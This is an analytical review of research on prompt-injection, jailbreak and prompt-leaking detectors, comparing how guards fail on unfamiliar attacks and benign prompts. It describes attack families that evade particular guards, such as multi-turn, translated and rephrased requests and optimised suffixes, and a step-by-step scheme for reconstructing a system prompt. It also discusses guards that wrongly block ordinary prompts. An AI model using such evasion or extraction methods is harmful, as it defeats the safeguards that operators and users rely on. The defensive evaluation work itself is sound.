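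This definition cannot protect a chatbot from its own users, because an ordinary user's prompt consists of instructions to an AI. Das and colleagues therefore assume that users are honest. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a rival system, raises two further doubts about such classifiers. The first, which it states as a hypothesis, is that they may wrongly flag the word "shall" in legal documents. The second is that nobody seems to have tested them on attacks disguised as ordinary professional prose.

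Some removal methods also need a separate detector to work safely. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) scores each sentence by how poorly it fits the application's trusted instruction, selects those that pass a threshold, and extends the selection to suspicious neighbours. If no sentence passes, the algorithm selects the highest-scoring one anyway, so it will delete part of every clean document unless a detector first checks whether there is anything to remove.

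### When to remove and when to block

Jia and colleagues describe a dilemma for service providers. Discarding contaminated material is safe but leaves the user's task undone, while cleaning it carries a small risk that the attack survives. In their Slack setting, cleaning completes 71% of tasks and lets 5% of attacks succeed. If discarding completes none, these figures imply that cleaning is better as long as a successful attack does less than about 14 times as much harm as a completed task does good. In the Travel setting the limit is about 10. An application that summarises reviews may well be below these limits, but an agent that can send money or delete files probably is not.

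In prompt injection, cleaning the prompt helps an honest user whose data someone else has tampered with. If the user wrote the jailbreak, a cleaned prompt benefits only the attacker, so a developer has little reason to accept any risk to complete the task. For direct prompts, masking may mainly soften false positives, because an honest user whose prompt the guard wrongly flags might lose a word or two instead of the whole query. The GuardNet paper does not measure how many tokens the guard marks in such prompts, and the rate could be high, since both stages use the same features.

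Masks don't help when the attack fills the whole prompt, as a role-play jailbreak or a single-sentence prompt-leaking query may. The correct mask then covers everything, and removing the masked text is the same as blocking the prompt. Jia and colleagues exclude this case because they consider locating an attack unnecessary if the attacker controls all the data. They did find that PromptLocate could accurately locate jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, but only after inserting them into unrelated text, which created a boundary between the attack and the rest of the prompt.

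Masks are also useful for investigation, where nobody needs to forward the result. Jia and colleagues split an injected prompt across three of ten product reviews and tried to identify those three. PromptLocate missed 2% to 4% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the benign ones. The segment-trained detector, run on each review separately, missed 32% to 64% and wrongly flagged 44% to 68%. There is less evidence that masks help explain detections to users or moderators. Hu and colleagues argue that heatmaps make detection easier to interpret, but they did not test this on people.

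| Purpose | Verdict on the whole prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Sufficient by itself. A false positive costs the user the whole query. | Adds little. Blocking on any marked token may cause many false positives. |
| Clean | Impossible, because a verdict has no location. | Works best on text inserted into honest material. Fails if the whole prompt is the attack, if the target will not refuse the request that remains, or if the mask removes too much of it. |
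| Review | Selects prompts for a moderator, who must read each in full. | Directs the moderator to a passage or its author. Misleads if many benign tokens are marked, as on LLM-Fuzzer. |
| Explain | Supports only a general notice that the guard flagged the prompt. | Can show the user which words caused the problem, but also shows an attacker. |
| Collect training data | Needs one label per prompt, which people can often assign by reading it. | Yields attack text to insert into new prompts. Labels require the original prompt or careful annotation, and have no clear meaning for attacks spread over several harmless prompts. |

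## Tests on attacks and benign prompts unlike the training data

A guard's verdicts and masks both depend on patterns in its training data. Once the guard is in use, attackers invent new methods, and ordinary users send kinds of prompts that the data doesn't include. Statisticians call this distribution shift. As the benchmark experiments showed, a random split can't measure its effect. Stricter tests leave a whole dataset or type of attack out of training, use newly written attacks, or add benign prompts that look like attacks. Scores usually fall in these tests, though some of the reported drops have causes other than the one the researchers name.

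### Leaving out a whole dataset

Large training sets usually merge public collections, many of which contain only attacks or only benign prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) merged 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts. It then combined two similar collections, leaving 17, of which six contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising where a prompt came from. If all the emails in the training data come from a benign archive, for example, the classifier may learn that emails are safe. Fomin trained a simple classifier to identify each prompt's source, and it was right for 96.6% of prompts.

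Fomin therefore trained classifiers on all the collections but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's hidden states, but a text classifier could learn the same shortcut. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 on random folds and 0.912 with whole collections left out. When an attack was paired with a benign prompt, the benign prompt scored higher in 0.4% of pairs on random folds and 8.8% with whole collections left out. With three other language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

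The effect varied greatly between collections. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a model, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it did not. On another collection, safeguard, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The average drop is therefore a poor predictor of a guard's accuracy on any particular new source.

AUC may have fallen partly because Fomin computed it by pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. A score of 0.6 from one classifier may mean the same as 0.8 from another, which lowers the pooled AUC even if each classifier ranks prompts well. But developers face a similar problem, since they have to set a threshold before they see the new attacks.

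Fomin also tried seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources. The best improved the overall result by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75. Deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Akhi left some types of attack out of training, as Nayan and colleagues did when they tested AdvGuard on an unseen family. The cross-domain test by Forough and colleagues was milder because it changed only the sentences around the PLeak query. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests the same detectors on several datasets, including jailbreaks, ordinary injection data, and a mix of injections and benign prompts chosen to resemble them. Separate results for each dataset are more useful than a single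 average because a guard may miss the attacks in one and flag the benign prompts in another.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Testing a finished guard on many attacks also reveals gaps in its training. Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks against a range of guards, with Llama 3 8B as the target model. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that each of three guards let through. Prompt Guard is the first version of Meta's model. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are larger language models trained as guards, and here they judge only the prompt. GuardReasoner writes an analysis before giving its verdict.

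| Attack | Method | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | Templates collected from the internet | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Mutated templates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Readable text evolved by a program | 42 | 2 | 1 |
| TAP | Rewriting by another language model | 94 | 6 | 7 |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 94 | 50 | 36 |
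| MultiJail | Request in Bengali | 100 | 80 | 35 |
| ActorAttack | Several turns | 100 | 76 | 74 |
| X-Teaming | Several turns, adapted to the replies | 100 | 98 | 96 |

Prompt Guard stopped every template but almost none of the requests that a language model had rewritten. The two larger guards did much better on rewritten requests, although all three were weak against attacks spread over several turns. (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming generate new prompts for each guard, so those rows don't compare the guards on identical text.)

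Wang and colleagues also ranked 13 guard configurations by the average of five normalised measures: successful attacks, attacks let through, delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard came first despite letting through about 60% of attacks on average, compared with 28% for GuardReasoner's prompt-reading version, which came last. This order results from the equal weighting, which makes delay and memory two-fifths of the score. A developer who cares mostly about security would rank the guards differently.

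The gap in detection also made little difference to how many attacks succeeded, because Llama 3 refused most of the attacks that Prompt Guard missed. On average, 23.7% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 16.3% with Prompt Guard and 13.5% with GuardReasoner. With a model that refuses less, a guard would stop more attacks that would otherwise succeed, so these success rates do not apply to other targets.

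### What 3,426 extra attacks changed

Prompt Guard's results suggest that a guard mostly detects attacks like those in its training data, but Meta has not released Prompt Guard's training data. The company 0DIN tested the idea more directly by retraining its own guard, SusFactor, without some of the attacks in its training data. 0DIN pays researchers to report jailbreaks that work on commercial models, and offers SusFactor to customers. SusFactor is a text encoder with 560 million parameters, and 3,426 of its 68,935 training prompts come from the reported attacks.

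0DIN tested both versions on 338 successful attacks from JailbreakBench and 100 benign prompts. Some of the attacks came from PAIR, which uses a language model to write persuasive versions of a request and revise them after refusals. Others came from DSN, which optimises a suffix, as GCG does. The DSN suffixes were built against two models, Vicuna and Llama.

| Measure | With the reported attacks | Without them |
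|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| All attacks missed | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| PAIR missed | 11.6% | 31.9% |
| GCG missed | 12.5% | 86.3% |
| DSN (Vicuna) missed | 12.6% | 95.8% |
| DSN (Llama) missed | 11.7% | 85.1% |

This is a vendor's test of its own product, and outsiders can't fully repeat it because the reported attacks are proprietary. The large effect is still plausible, since it fits Akhi's finding that 24 examples were enough to teach a classifier two new types of attack. The test is weaker evidence that a developer needs to buy such data. The losses were largest for suffix attacks, which the remaining public data apparently covered poorly. Anyone can generate these suffixes with published code. A third version, trained with 3,426 generated suffix attacks instead of the reported ones, would have shown how much of the gain depends on 0DIN's collection.

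0DIN infers from the nearly equal miss rates in the first column that SusFactor detects adversarial intent rather than the technique. The second column is evidence against this, because the version trained without the reported attacks missed almost all the DSN prompts, even though the intent behind a prompt doesn't depend on which version is tested. A simpler explanation is that the full training data covered all four groups.

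0DIN also tested Prompt Guard 2. Its AUC was 0.946, too close to SusFactor's for 0DIN to claim a significant difference. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 79.7% of PAIR attacks but only 2.1% of DSN attacks. Judging by the percentages, the PAIR figure is probably based on only 69 prompts, but the gap is too large to be chance. The first Prompt Guard had a similar weakness against TAP in tests by Wang and colleagues. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to detect explicit attempts to override instructions, which a persuasive request may not contain. A developer who wants to stop persuasion therefore needs a different guard or further training, but could not tell this from the AUC.

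### New prompts and contaminated benchmarks

When a guard's training data are secret, outside researchers can't check whether the data include the test prompts (contamination), but they can write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company security review. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts (91.0%) but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

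Young calculated such gaps for most of the guards, but about 38% of the public prompts were benign, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that flags very little will therefore score much worse on the new set even if novelty makes no difference. The last two columns give estimates, based on the published figures, of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. These estimates assume that each guard did about as well on the ten new benign prompts as on benign prompts overall. All figures are percentages.

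| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

Llama Guard's 26-point gap almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. It caught few harmful prompts in either set, and its higher score on the public set came from letting benign prompts through. For the three best guards, by contrast, the drop is real and large.

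Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but acknowledges that the data can't prove it, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Isolating contamination would require new prompts written in the same style as the public ones. Labeling is also difficult. One prompt labeled as a new attack comes from someone who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to a vendor database. Whether that is an attack depends on who is asking, which a guard can't determine from the prompt. Young's annotators agreed almost perfectly, but that shows only that they applied the same standard.

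The smaller Granite Guardian flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, so it apparently gave no usable classification for the rest. Young describes it as the best at generalising because its accuracy fell least, but these results make that a poor reason to choose it. In 11.1% of all cases it wrote a substantive answer to the prompt instead of classifying it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%. An encoder classifier cannot fail this way because it outputs only scores.

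### A second GuardNet

*GuardNet: Ensemble Strategies of Shallow Neural Networks* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard unrelated to the graph-based GuardNet. It averages the outputs of three small recurrent networks with about 47 million parameters in total, and takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Its F1 was 0.92 on 50 prompts generated by a language model, though the researchers acknowledge that these prompts may repeat publicly known attacks. On 200 requests from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half benign, its F1 was 0.71.

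Both figures overstate the guard's performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds by looking at the test results. On the 50 prompts, F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and reached 0.92 only after they tried others. On the 200 requests, the guard flagged 53% of the benign ones at the best threshold, and its F1 was only about 0.05 above the 0.667 it would get by flagging everything.

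Neves and colleagues' main evidence of contamination is that ProtectAI's second detector had a perfect F1 on the 50 prompts and an F1 of zero on the 200 JailbreakBench requests. They attribute this to memorisation, but a difference in task is more likely. The JailbreakBench requests are plainly worded, and ProtectAI built the detector to find injected instructions, not harmful topics. Fomin, using other collections, also found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests.

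The comparison also contains an error. The table should list each guard's best F1 over all thresholds, but a low enough threshold flags everything and gives 0.667, so a best F1 of zero is impossible. The researchers must have used a fixed threshold for ProtectAI's detector and the best one for their own. AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, and by that measure their guard did lead, 0.747 to 0.600. The experiment somewhat supports their view that varied training data matter more than size, but it offers very little support for the claim of contamination.

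### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Distribution shift also affects benign prompts. A guard may have learned to react to the word "ignore" alone, because it is common in prompt injections, and so flag a harmless question like "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the NotInject test set to measure this.

1. They ranked words by frequency in injection data and in benign data, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the injection data.
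2. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks, which left 113.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The final set has 113 prompts of each kind, 339 in total.

The table gives the percentage of benign prompts each guard passed and the percentage of attacks it caught.

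| Guard | NotInject passed | Other benign prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| ProtectAI (second version) | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 100%, although Li and Liu describe scores below 60% as close to random guessing. Llama Guard's 99.7% is therefore much less impressive given its 28.3% on attacks. Trigger words can't fully explain the low scores of Prompt Guard and deepset, since both guards also flagged most of the other benign prompts. The effect of trigger words is clearer for ProtectAI's detector, whose false positive rate was 14% on other benign prompts and 43% on NotInject.

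Li and Liu's remedy is InjecGuard, which they later renamed PIGuard. They first train an encoder classifier as usual, then give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini writes 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu then train a new classifier from scratch with these prompts added. The share of NotInject prompts that passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the classifier also detected slightly more attacks. Continuing to train the old classifier instead brought the share to only 68.1%.

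The new classifier would probably score below 87.3% on natural prompts. The same language model wrote both the extra training prompts and NotInject, following the same instructions, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that model's style. But it also passed 85.7% of other benign prompts, up from 81.4%, which suggests that part of the improvement is general.

Some newer guards do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none in either group. Most of these guards look mainly for harmful content, so words such as "ignore" are unlikely to trigger them. Their low false positive rates therefore don't show that they would detect an injection.

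A detector can flag harmless prompts because of their format, just as it can because of a suspicious word. After Akhi added the 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, the classifier detected 96.0% of attacks in new encodings, up from 23.3%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts that it passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The classifier had learned to treat encoded text as an attack because the training data contained no harmless encoded examples. ProtectAI's second detector, which caught every encoded attack in Akhi's main test, passed only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts.

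Blocking all encoded text might be acceptable for a shop's assistant, since few customers would send any, but it would make a coding assistant turn away many legitimate users. Akhi proposes adding harmless encoded prompts to the training data but has not tested whether detection would then stay high. A developer who adds examples of a new attack should also add benign prompts in the same form, or at least measure how many of them the guard now flags.

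### Detectors that read the model's internals

Some researchers conclude that detectors should classify something other than a prompt's text. *Spectral Guardrails* argues this most strongly, claiming that paraphrase defeats text-based detectors. Its detector instead measures how the target model's attention connects the tokens of a prompt. The paper argues mathematically that a successful injection must break up these connections, and reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.99 across seven models.

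Its comparison with text-based detectors does not fully support the claim. On the benchmark with the fewest lexical patterns, the detector had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a method based on TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are. If wording were nearly useless on that benchmark, a method that uses only words should have scored close to 0.5, which is chance. A fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier also beat the new detector on one of three benchmarks. A direct test of the claim would be to paraphrase the attacks, check that they still work, and measure how far each detector's score falls.

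*GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph from the target's internals, with nodes for tokens at different layers. With the detector in place, 1.9% of attacks succeeded against Llama 2 7B and 7.8% against Vicuna 7B. These rates are not directly comparable with a guard's recall, since an attack also fails if the detector misses it and the target refuses. The system refused 7.1% of benign prompts with Llama 2 and 6.8% with Vicuna. Refusing about one benign prompt in 14 would be a serious problem for most applications.

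Fomin compared internal probes with text-based guards on the same prompts, always leaving the tested collection out of the probes' training data. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, at its stricter threshold, caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and 53.1% of indirect injections, against 48.5% and 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. It also flagged 3.7% of benign prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4%. Fomin reports that probes still lead on indirect injections when the false positive rates are equal. Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% of attempts to extract hidden information, the kind of attack closest to prompt leaking, while the probe caught 68.7%. This result shows that reading a model's internals is not always an advantage, but it doesn't prove that text is better for detecting these attacks, because Prompt Guard 2 may have been trained on similar ones.

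Detectors that use a language model's internals are also less reliable under distribution shift. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four of them on four language models. One, MTK, compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 stored examples. When they set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts written by real users. When they recalibrated the thresholds on real prompts for a 1% false positive rate, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across 12 attack families.

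MTK could also miss harmful prompts when an adversarial suffix was added. On Llama 3, it caught 96.9% of 850 harmful prompts without a suffix but 0.7% of the same prompts with one. Windowed perplexity, a statistic computed from the text, caught every prompt in the original dataset for this suffix attack on three of the four models. Replacing 200 of MTK's stored examples with ones resembling the attack raised its detection of prompts in that dataset on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral 7B, the same change made detection of this attack slightly worse and cut average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. The choice of examples evidently matters as much for these detectors as for text classifiers.

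Developers who rent a closed model can't use such detectors, so Fomin suggests running a small open model beside the target as a surrogate and reading the surrogate's internals instead. This would be a prompt-only guard, and Fomin's results apply to it fairly directly because the probes classified prompts without reference to any particular target. But an eight-billion-parameter surrogate has about 90 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard 2. The mathematical argument in *Spectral Guardrails* would also not apply, because it concerns what happens inside a model when an injection succeeds, and an injection that works on the target may fail on the surrogate.

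## Experiments with prompt-leaking attackers and a live guard

The tests on unfamiliar data used a fixed set of prompts. Someone attacking a live application can read each answer or refusal before writing the next query. Such an attacker may never need to send an openly suspicious query, especially when trying to extract a system prompt.

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant what guidelines it follows on refunds, then asks for the precise wording, whether the list is complete, and what other guidelines there are. An honest customer could ask any one of these questions, but together they look like an attempt to reconstruct the system prompt. A guard that judges each query separately must either block questions that honest customers ask or let the whole series through.

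### How AdvGuard links queries

AdvGuard, the guard by Nayan and colleagues, keeps a record of each user's session. It reads only the queries, not the answers or the system prompt, and works in three stages.

1. A DeBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on prompt-leaking attempts, gives each query a score between 0 and 1. AdvGuard blocks the query if the score exceeds 0.8.
2. A small encoder turns each query that passes into a vector. AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their similarity w exceeds a threshold τ. Linked queries form groups, and the score of a group is the sum of its similarities, s = Σ w. Once a group has 30 queries, an outlier test checks whether its score is unusually high for the session.
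3. A graph network classifies each outlying group as extraction or benign. If the answer is extraction, AdvGuard denies all further queries in the session.

Nayan and colleagues set τ to the 80th percentile of the similarity between each of 10,000 varied benign queries and its second-nearest neighbour. This value should link repeated versions of one question but rarely link unrelated questions.

The outlier test is Grubbs' test, which computes

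G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation.

Suppose a session has six groups with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.6 and 24. The mean is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 9.4, so G = 2.04. This is above 1.94, the critical value for six groups at the 1% significance level, so the group that scored 24 goes to the graph network.

A fixed threshold would work much worse, because the score of any long conversation keeps growing. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, flagging every group with a score of at least 0.5 produced a false positive rate of 49.6%, compared with 6.7% for the outlier test. But the outlier test needs other groups for comparison, and Nayan and colleagues do not explain how it handles a session with only one, which an attacker who asks about nothing else might produce.

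### A chain and a star

Two groups of queries can have the same score but different shapes. In a chain, each query resembles the one before it, as when a user keeps refining a request. In a star, every later query resembles the first, as when a user keeps rewording one question. With five queries and a similarity of 0.8 on every link, a chain and a star both score 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

To capture the difference, AdvGuard converts each group into a line graph. Every link becomes a point, and two points are connected if the original links share a query. The graph network then updates the value of each point from its neighbours. In a standard network of this type, the first step computes

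x_i′ = Σ_j x_j / √(d_i d_j),

where the sum runs over point i and its neighbours, and d is a point's number of connections plus one. All the points start at 0.8. At the end of the chain, d is 2 and the neighbour's d is 3, so the new value is 0.8/2 + 0.8/√6 = 0.73.

| | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Links between queries | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5 |
| Group score | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Points in the line graph | 4 | 4 |
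| Connections in the line graph | 3 | 6 |
| Values after one step | 0.73, 0.86, 0.86, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

The averages are almost equal (0.79 and 0.80), but the network also applies learned weights and a non-linear function at each step. For example, a unit that outputs only the excess over 0.8 averages 0.03 for the chain and 0 for the star. AdvGuard uses three such layers, averages the results and classifies the average.

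Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that neither shape is a sign of an attack. A student who revises one paragraph many times may also produce a long chain. The network receives only the similarities and their arrangement, so it cannot use the words to tell the student from an attacker. It has to rely on differences between the benign and adversarial groups in its training data.

There is some evidence that the network helps. On WildChat, it reduced false positives from 6.7% to 3.2% without missing any more attacks. Nayan and colleagues call graph modelling necessary, because a simple network without the connections averaged only 40.5% accuracy while the three-layer graph network scored nearly 100%. However, guessing would give 50% if the two classes were equally common, so the simple network may just have failed to train. In that case, its score is little evidence of the graph's value.

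### Detection in mixed traffic

For the main test, Nayan and colleagues shuffled attack queries into five sets of benign prompts, including maths problems, film-review sentences and general instructions. The attacks came from four automated methods: PLeak; a method by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito that uses repeated rephrasing; PromptFuzz, which mutates existing attacks; and LeakAgent, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning to extract private text.

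The researchers compared AdvGuard with Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from ProtectAI. The table gives the range over the five sets, in percent.

| Measure | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, repeated rephrasing | 94.5–96.9 | 92.0–96.4 | 91.1–100.0 |
| Recall, PromptFuzz | 91.0–94.7 | 92.8–94.5 | 93.3–99.9 |
| Recall, LeakAgent | 34.9–35.5 | 71.3–72.4 | 94.1–99.5 |
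| Recall, PLeak | 56.7–57.4 | 77.3–78.5 | 94.4–98.7 |
| False positive rate, all tests | 3.4–12.5 | 0.7–7.0 | 0.0–3.4 |

AdvGuard's advantage is mostly on LeakAgent and PLeak. On repeated rephrasing, Prompt Guard 2 caught more attacks than AdvGuard in two of the five sets. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attempt to extract hidden information in Fomin's results, but that does not extend to the optimised attacks, where its recall was low. The comparison somewhat favours AdvGuard, because Nayan and colleagues trained it to detect prompt leaking and ran the other two guards as released.

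The false positive rates of the other guards are harder to trust. Prompt Guard 2 classifies each query separately, so its rate on a set of benign prompts should not depend on which attack is mixed in. But on the general instructions, the rate ranged from 3.9% to 12.5% across attacks. Chance cannot explain this difference, because each test had thousands of prompts.

The F1 scores also need care. Nayan and colleagues describe a mix of one attack for every nine benign queries. On the maths problems with repeated rephrasing, AdvGuard had a recall of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 3.4%. With that mix, precision would be 77% and F1 would be 86.7. The published F1 is 98.1, which at these rates requires nearly equal numbers of attacks and benign queries.

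The share of attacks seems to vary between the other tests too. On ChatAlpaca, a set of multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard's F1 was 98.1 in one test and 94.4 in another, even though the second test had fewer false positives (1.2% against 1.8%) and almost the same recall. Only the second F1 matches a ratio of one attack to nine benign prompts.

Counting false positives per query also understates the harm they do in a session-level guard. When AdvGuard wrongly classifies a group as extraction, the user loses access for the rest of the session, not just one answer. Nayan and colleagues do not report what share of honest users this would affect.

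### Attack families left out of training

Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard on three of the four attack methods and tested it on the fourth. Recall was 99.9% when PLeak was the held-out method and 100% for each of the others, with no false positives. Text classifiers usually do much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

One reason may be that the test classified graphs rather than individual queries. A new attack method can use completely different words and still produce many similar queries, which is enough for the graph network to detect it. The test is good evidence that AdvGuard can detect a new automated attack of this kind, but not that it can detect attacks that need only a few queries or whose queries do not resemble one another.

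The benign graphs were probably also easier than real traffic. The network flagged none of them, whereas AdvGuard flagged up to 3.4% of benign queries in the mixed streams.

### Leakage with the guard in the attack loop

To measure how much of a system prompt an attacker obtains, Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, and four target models (GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). Recall does not measure this directly, because a single missed query can reveal anywhere from none of the prompt to all of it. AdvGuard answered every blocked query with the same denial message, and the researchers compared the reconstructed text with the real system prompt.

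They ran the same test with four other defences. The sandwich defence puts protective instructions before and after the user's query. The filter removes parts of the system prompt from the answer. Prompt obfuscation replaces the system prompt with an optimised version that is harder to extract. The fourth, from *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), tests each answer for leakage and replaces the answer if it finds any.

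The table gives the range over both attacks and all four models. Exact match is the share of system prompts that the attack recovered completely. Substring match also counts reconstructions that contain the whole prompt along with other text. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73–0.95 | 0.74–0.98 | 0.91–0.98 |
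| Sandwich | 0.22–0.93 | 0.37–0.95 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Filter | 0.00–0.19 | 0.09–0.33 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 0.00–0.04 | 0.01–0.14 | 0.13–0.61 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.12–0.37 |
| AdvGuard | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.52 |

AdvGuard nearly eliminated complete leaks without access to the answers or the system prompt. Its worst result was against LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5, where ROUGE-L was 0.52 but exact match was only 0.01. A developer who looked only at exact match would miss substantial partial leakage.

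The attacks in this experiment were adaptive only in that they could respond to answers and denials. They did not use knowledge of how AdvGuard works. Guards generally do worse against attackers who optimise against them, so these results are probably close to a best case. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who coordinate several accounts and attacks that arrive through documents or tools.

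### Before the thirtieth query

The session stages do nothing until 30 linked queries have passed the first stage. By then, the target may already have answered 29 of them. Before that, AdvGuard is an ordinary prompt-only guard whose protection depends on the DeBERTa classifier.

Nayan and colleagues report that this classifier caught 95.0% to 99.7% of the attacks in five curated collections and flagged at most 1.2% of benign prompts. In the ablation, which added attacks to three sets of conversations, it caught 69% of attacks and flagged between 1.9% and 18.3% of benign queries. The curated attacks include many overt requests, and some may resemble the classifier's training data, so 69% is probably the better estimate of how many automated attacks it would catch. At that rate, if the misses were independent, an attacker who sent four different queries would get at least one past the classifier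 77% of the time.

In the main test on the same three sets of conversations, Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard caught 85% to 90% of attacks. If the attacks were the same, AdvGuard's first stage was the weakest of the three classifiers, and replacing it might improve the system.

The false positive rates in the ablation are inconsistent. Any query that the first stage blocks stays blocked, so the full system must flag at least as many benign queries as the first stage alone. Yet on WildChat the first stage flagged 18.3% and the full system flagged 3.2%. On the film-review sentences, the first stage flagged 1.2% and the full system 0.0%, though these figures come from separate experiments. Nayan and colleagues may have measured the later stages with the first one switched off. If so, the complete system would have a higher false positive rate than they report, and on WildChat it would be at least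 18.3% at the same threshold.

AdvGuard's reported recall also reaches 100% once the session stages are on. It can't have blocked every attack query on arrival, because the first stage missed 31% and the session stages had to wait for 30 queries. The figure probably includes all the queries in a flagged group, including some the target had already answered.

Waiting for a longer history makes the session stages more accurate. The table shows one representative case, in percent.

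| Queries required in a group | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.2 | 61.8 | 71.6 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| False positive rate | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Reducing the requirement from 30 to 20 would lower recall here by about one point and stop an attack ten queries earlier. This seems worthwhile if an attacker can learn much from ten answers. Reducing it to 10 would leave more than a third of the attack queries undetected.

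The near-zero leakage is surprising given these limits, and the way the experiment handled PLeak may partly explain it. The original attack searches on the attacker's own shadow model and sends only a few finished queries to the target. Nayan and colleagues instead sent all the candidate queries to the protected application, so AdvGuard received a long series of similar queries that a real PLeak attacker would never send.

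The first stage may also have stopped most of the queries that would have worked. To find out, Nayan and colleagues could repeat the experiment with the session stages switched off and each attacker limited to, say, ten queries. The result would also be the most useful to developers who want a guard that judges each query separately.

### Multi-turn jailbreaks

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents G-Guard, which uses graphs to detect jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. Unlike AdvGuard's graph network, G-Guard uses the subject matter of the queries.

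1. A program extracts the people, objects and topics in each query and the relations between them. These become the points and links of a graph.
2. The query itself becomes another point, with links to everything it mentions.
3. G-Guard merges this graph with those of earlier queries, so that a new question can connect to a harmful topic from several turns ago.
4. It combines the queries into one vector, finds the most similar question in a database of labelled examples, and adds that question and its label to the graph.
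5. A graph network classifies the latest query as harmful or benign.

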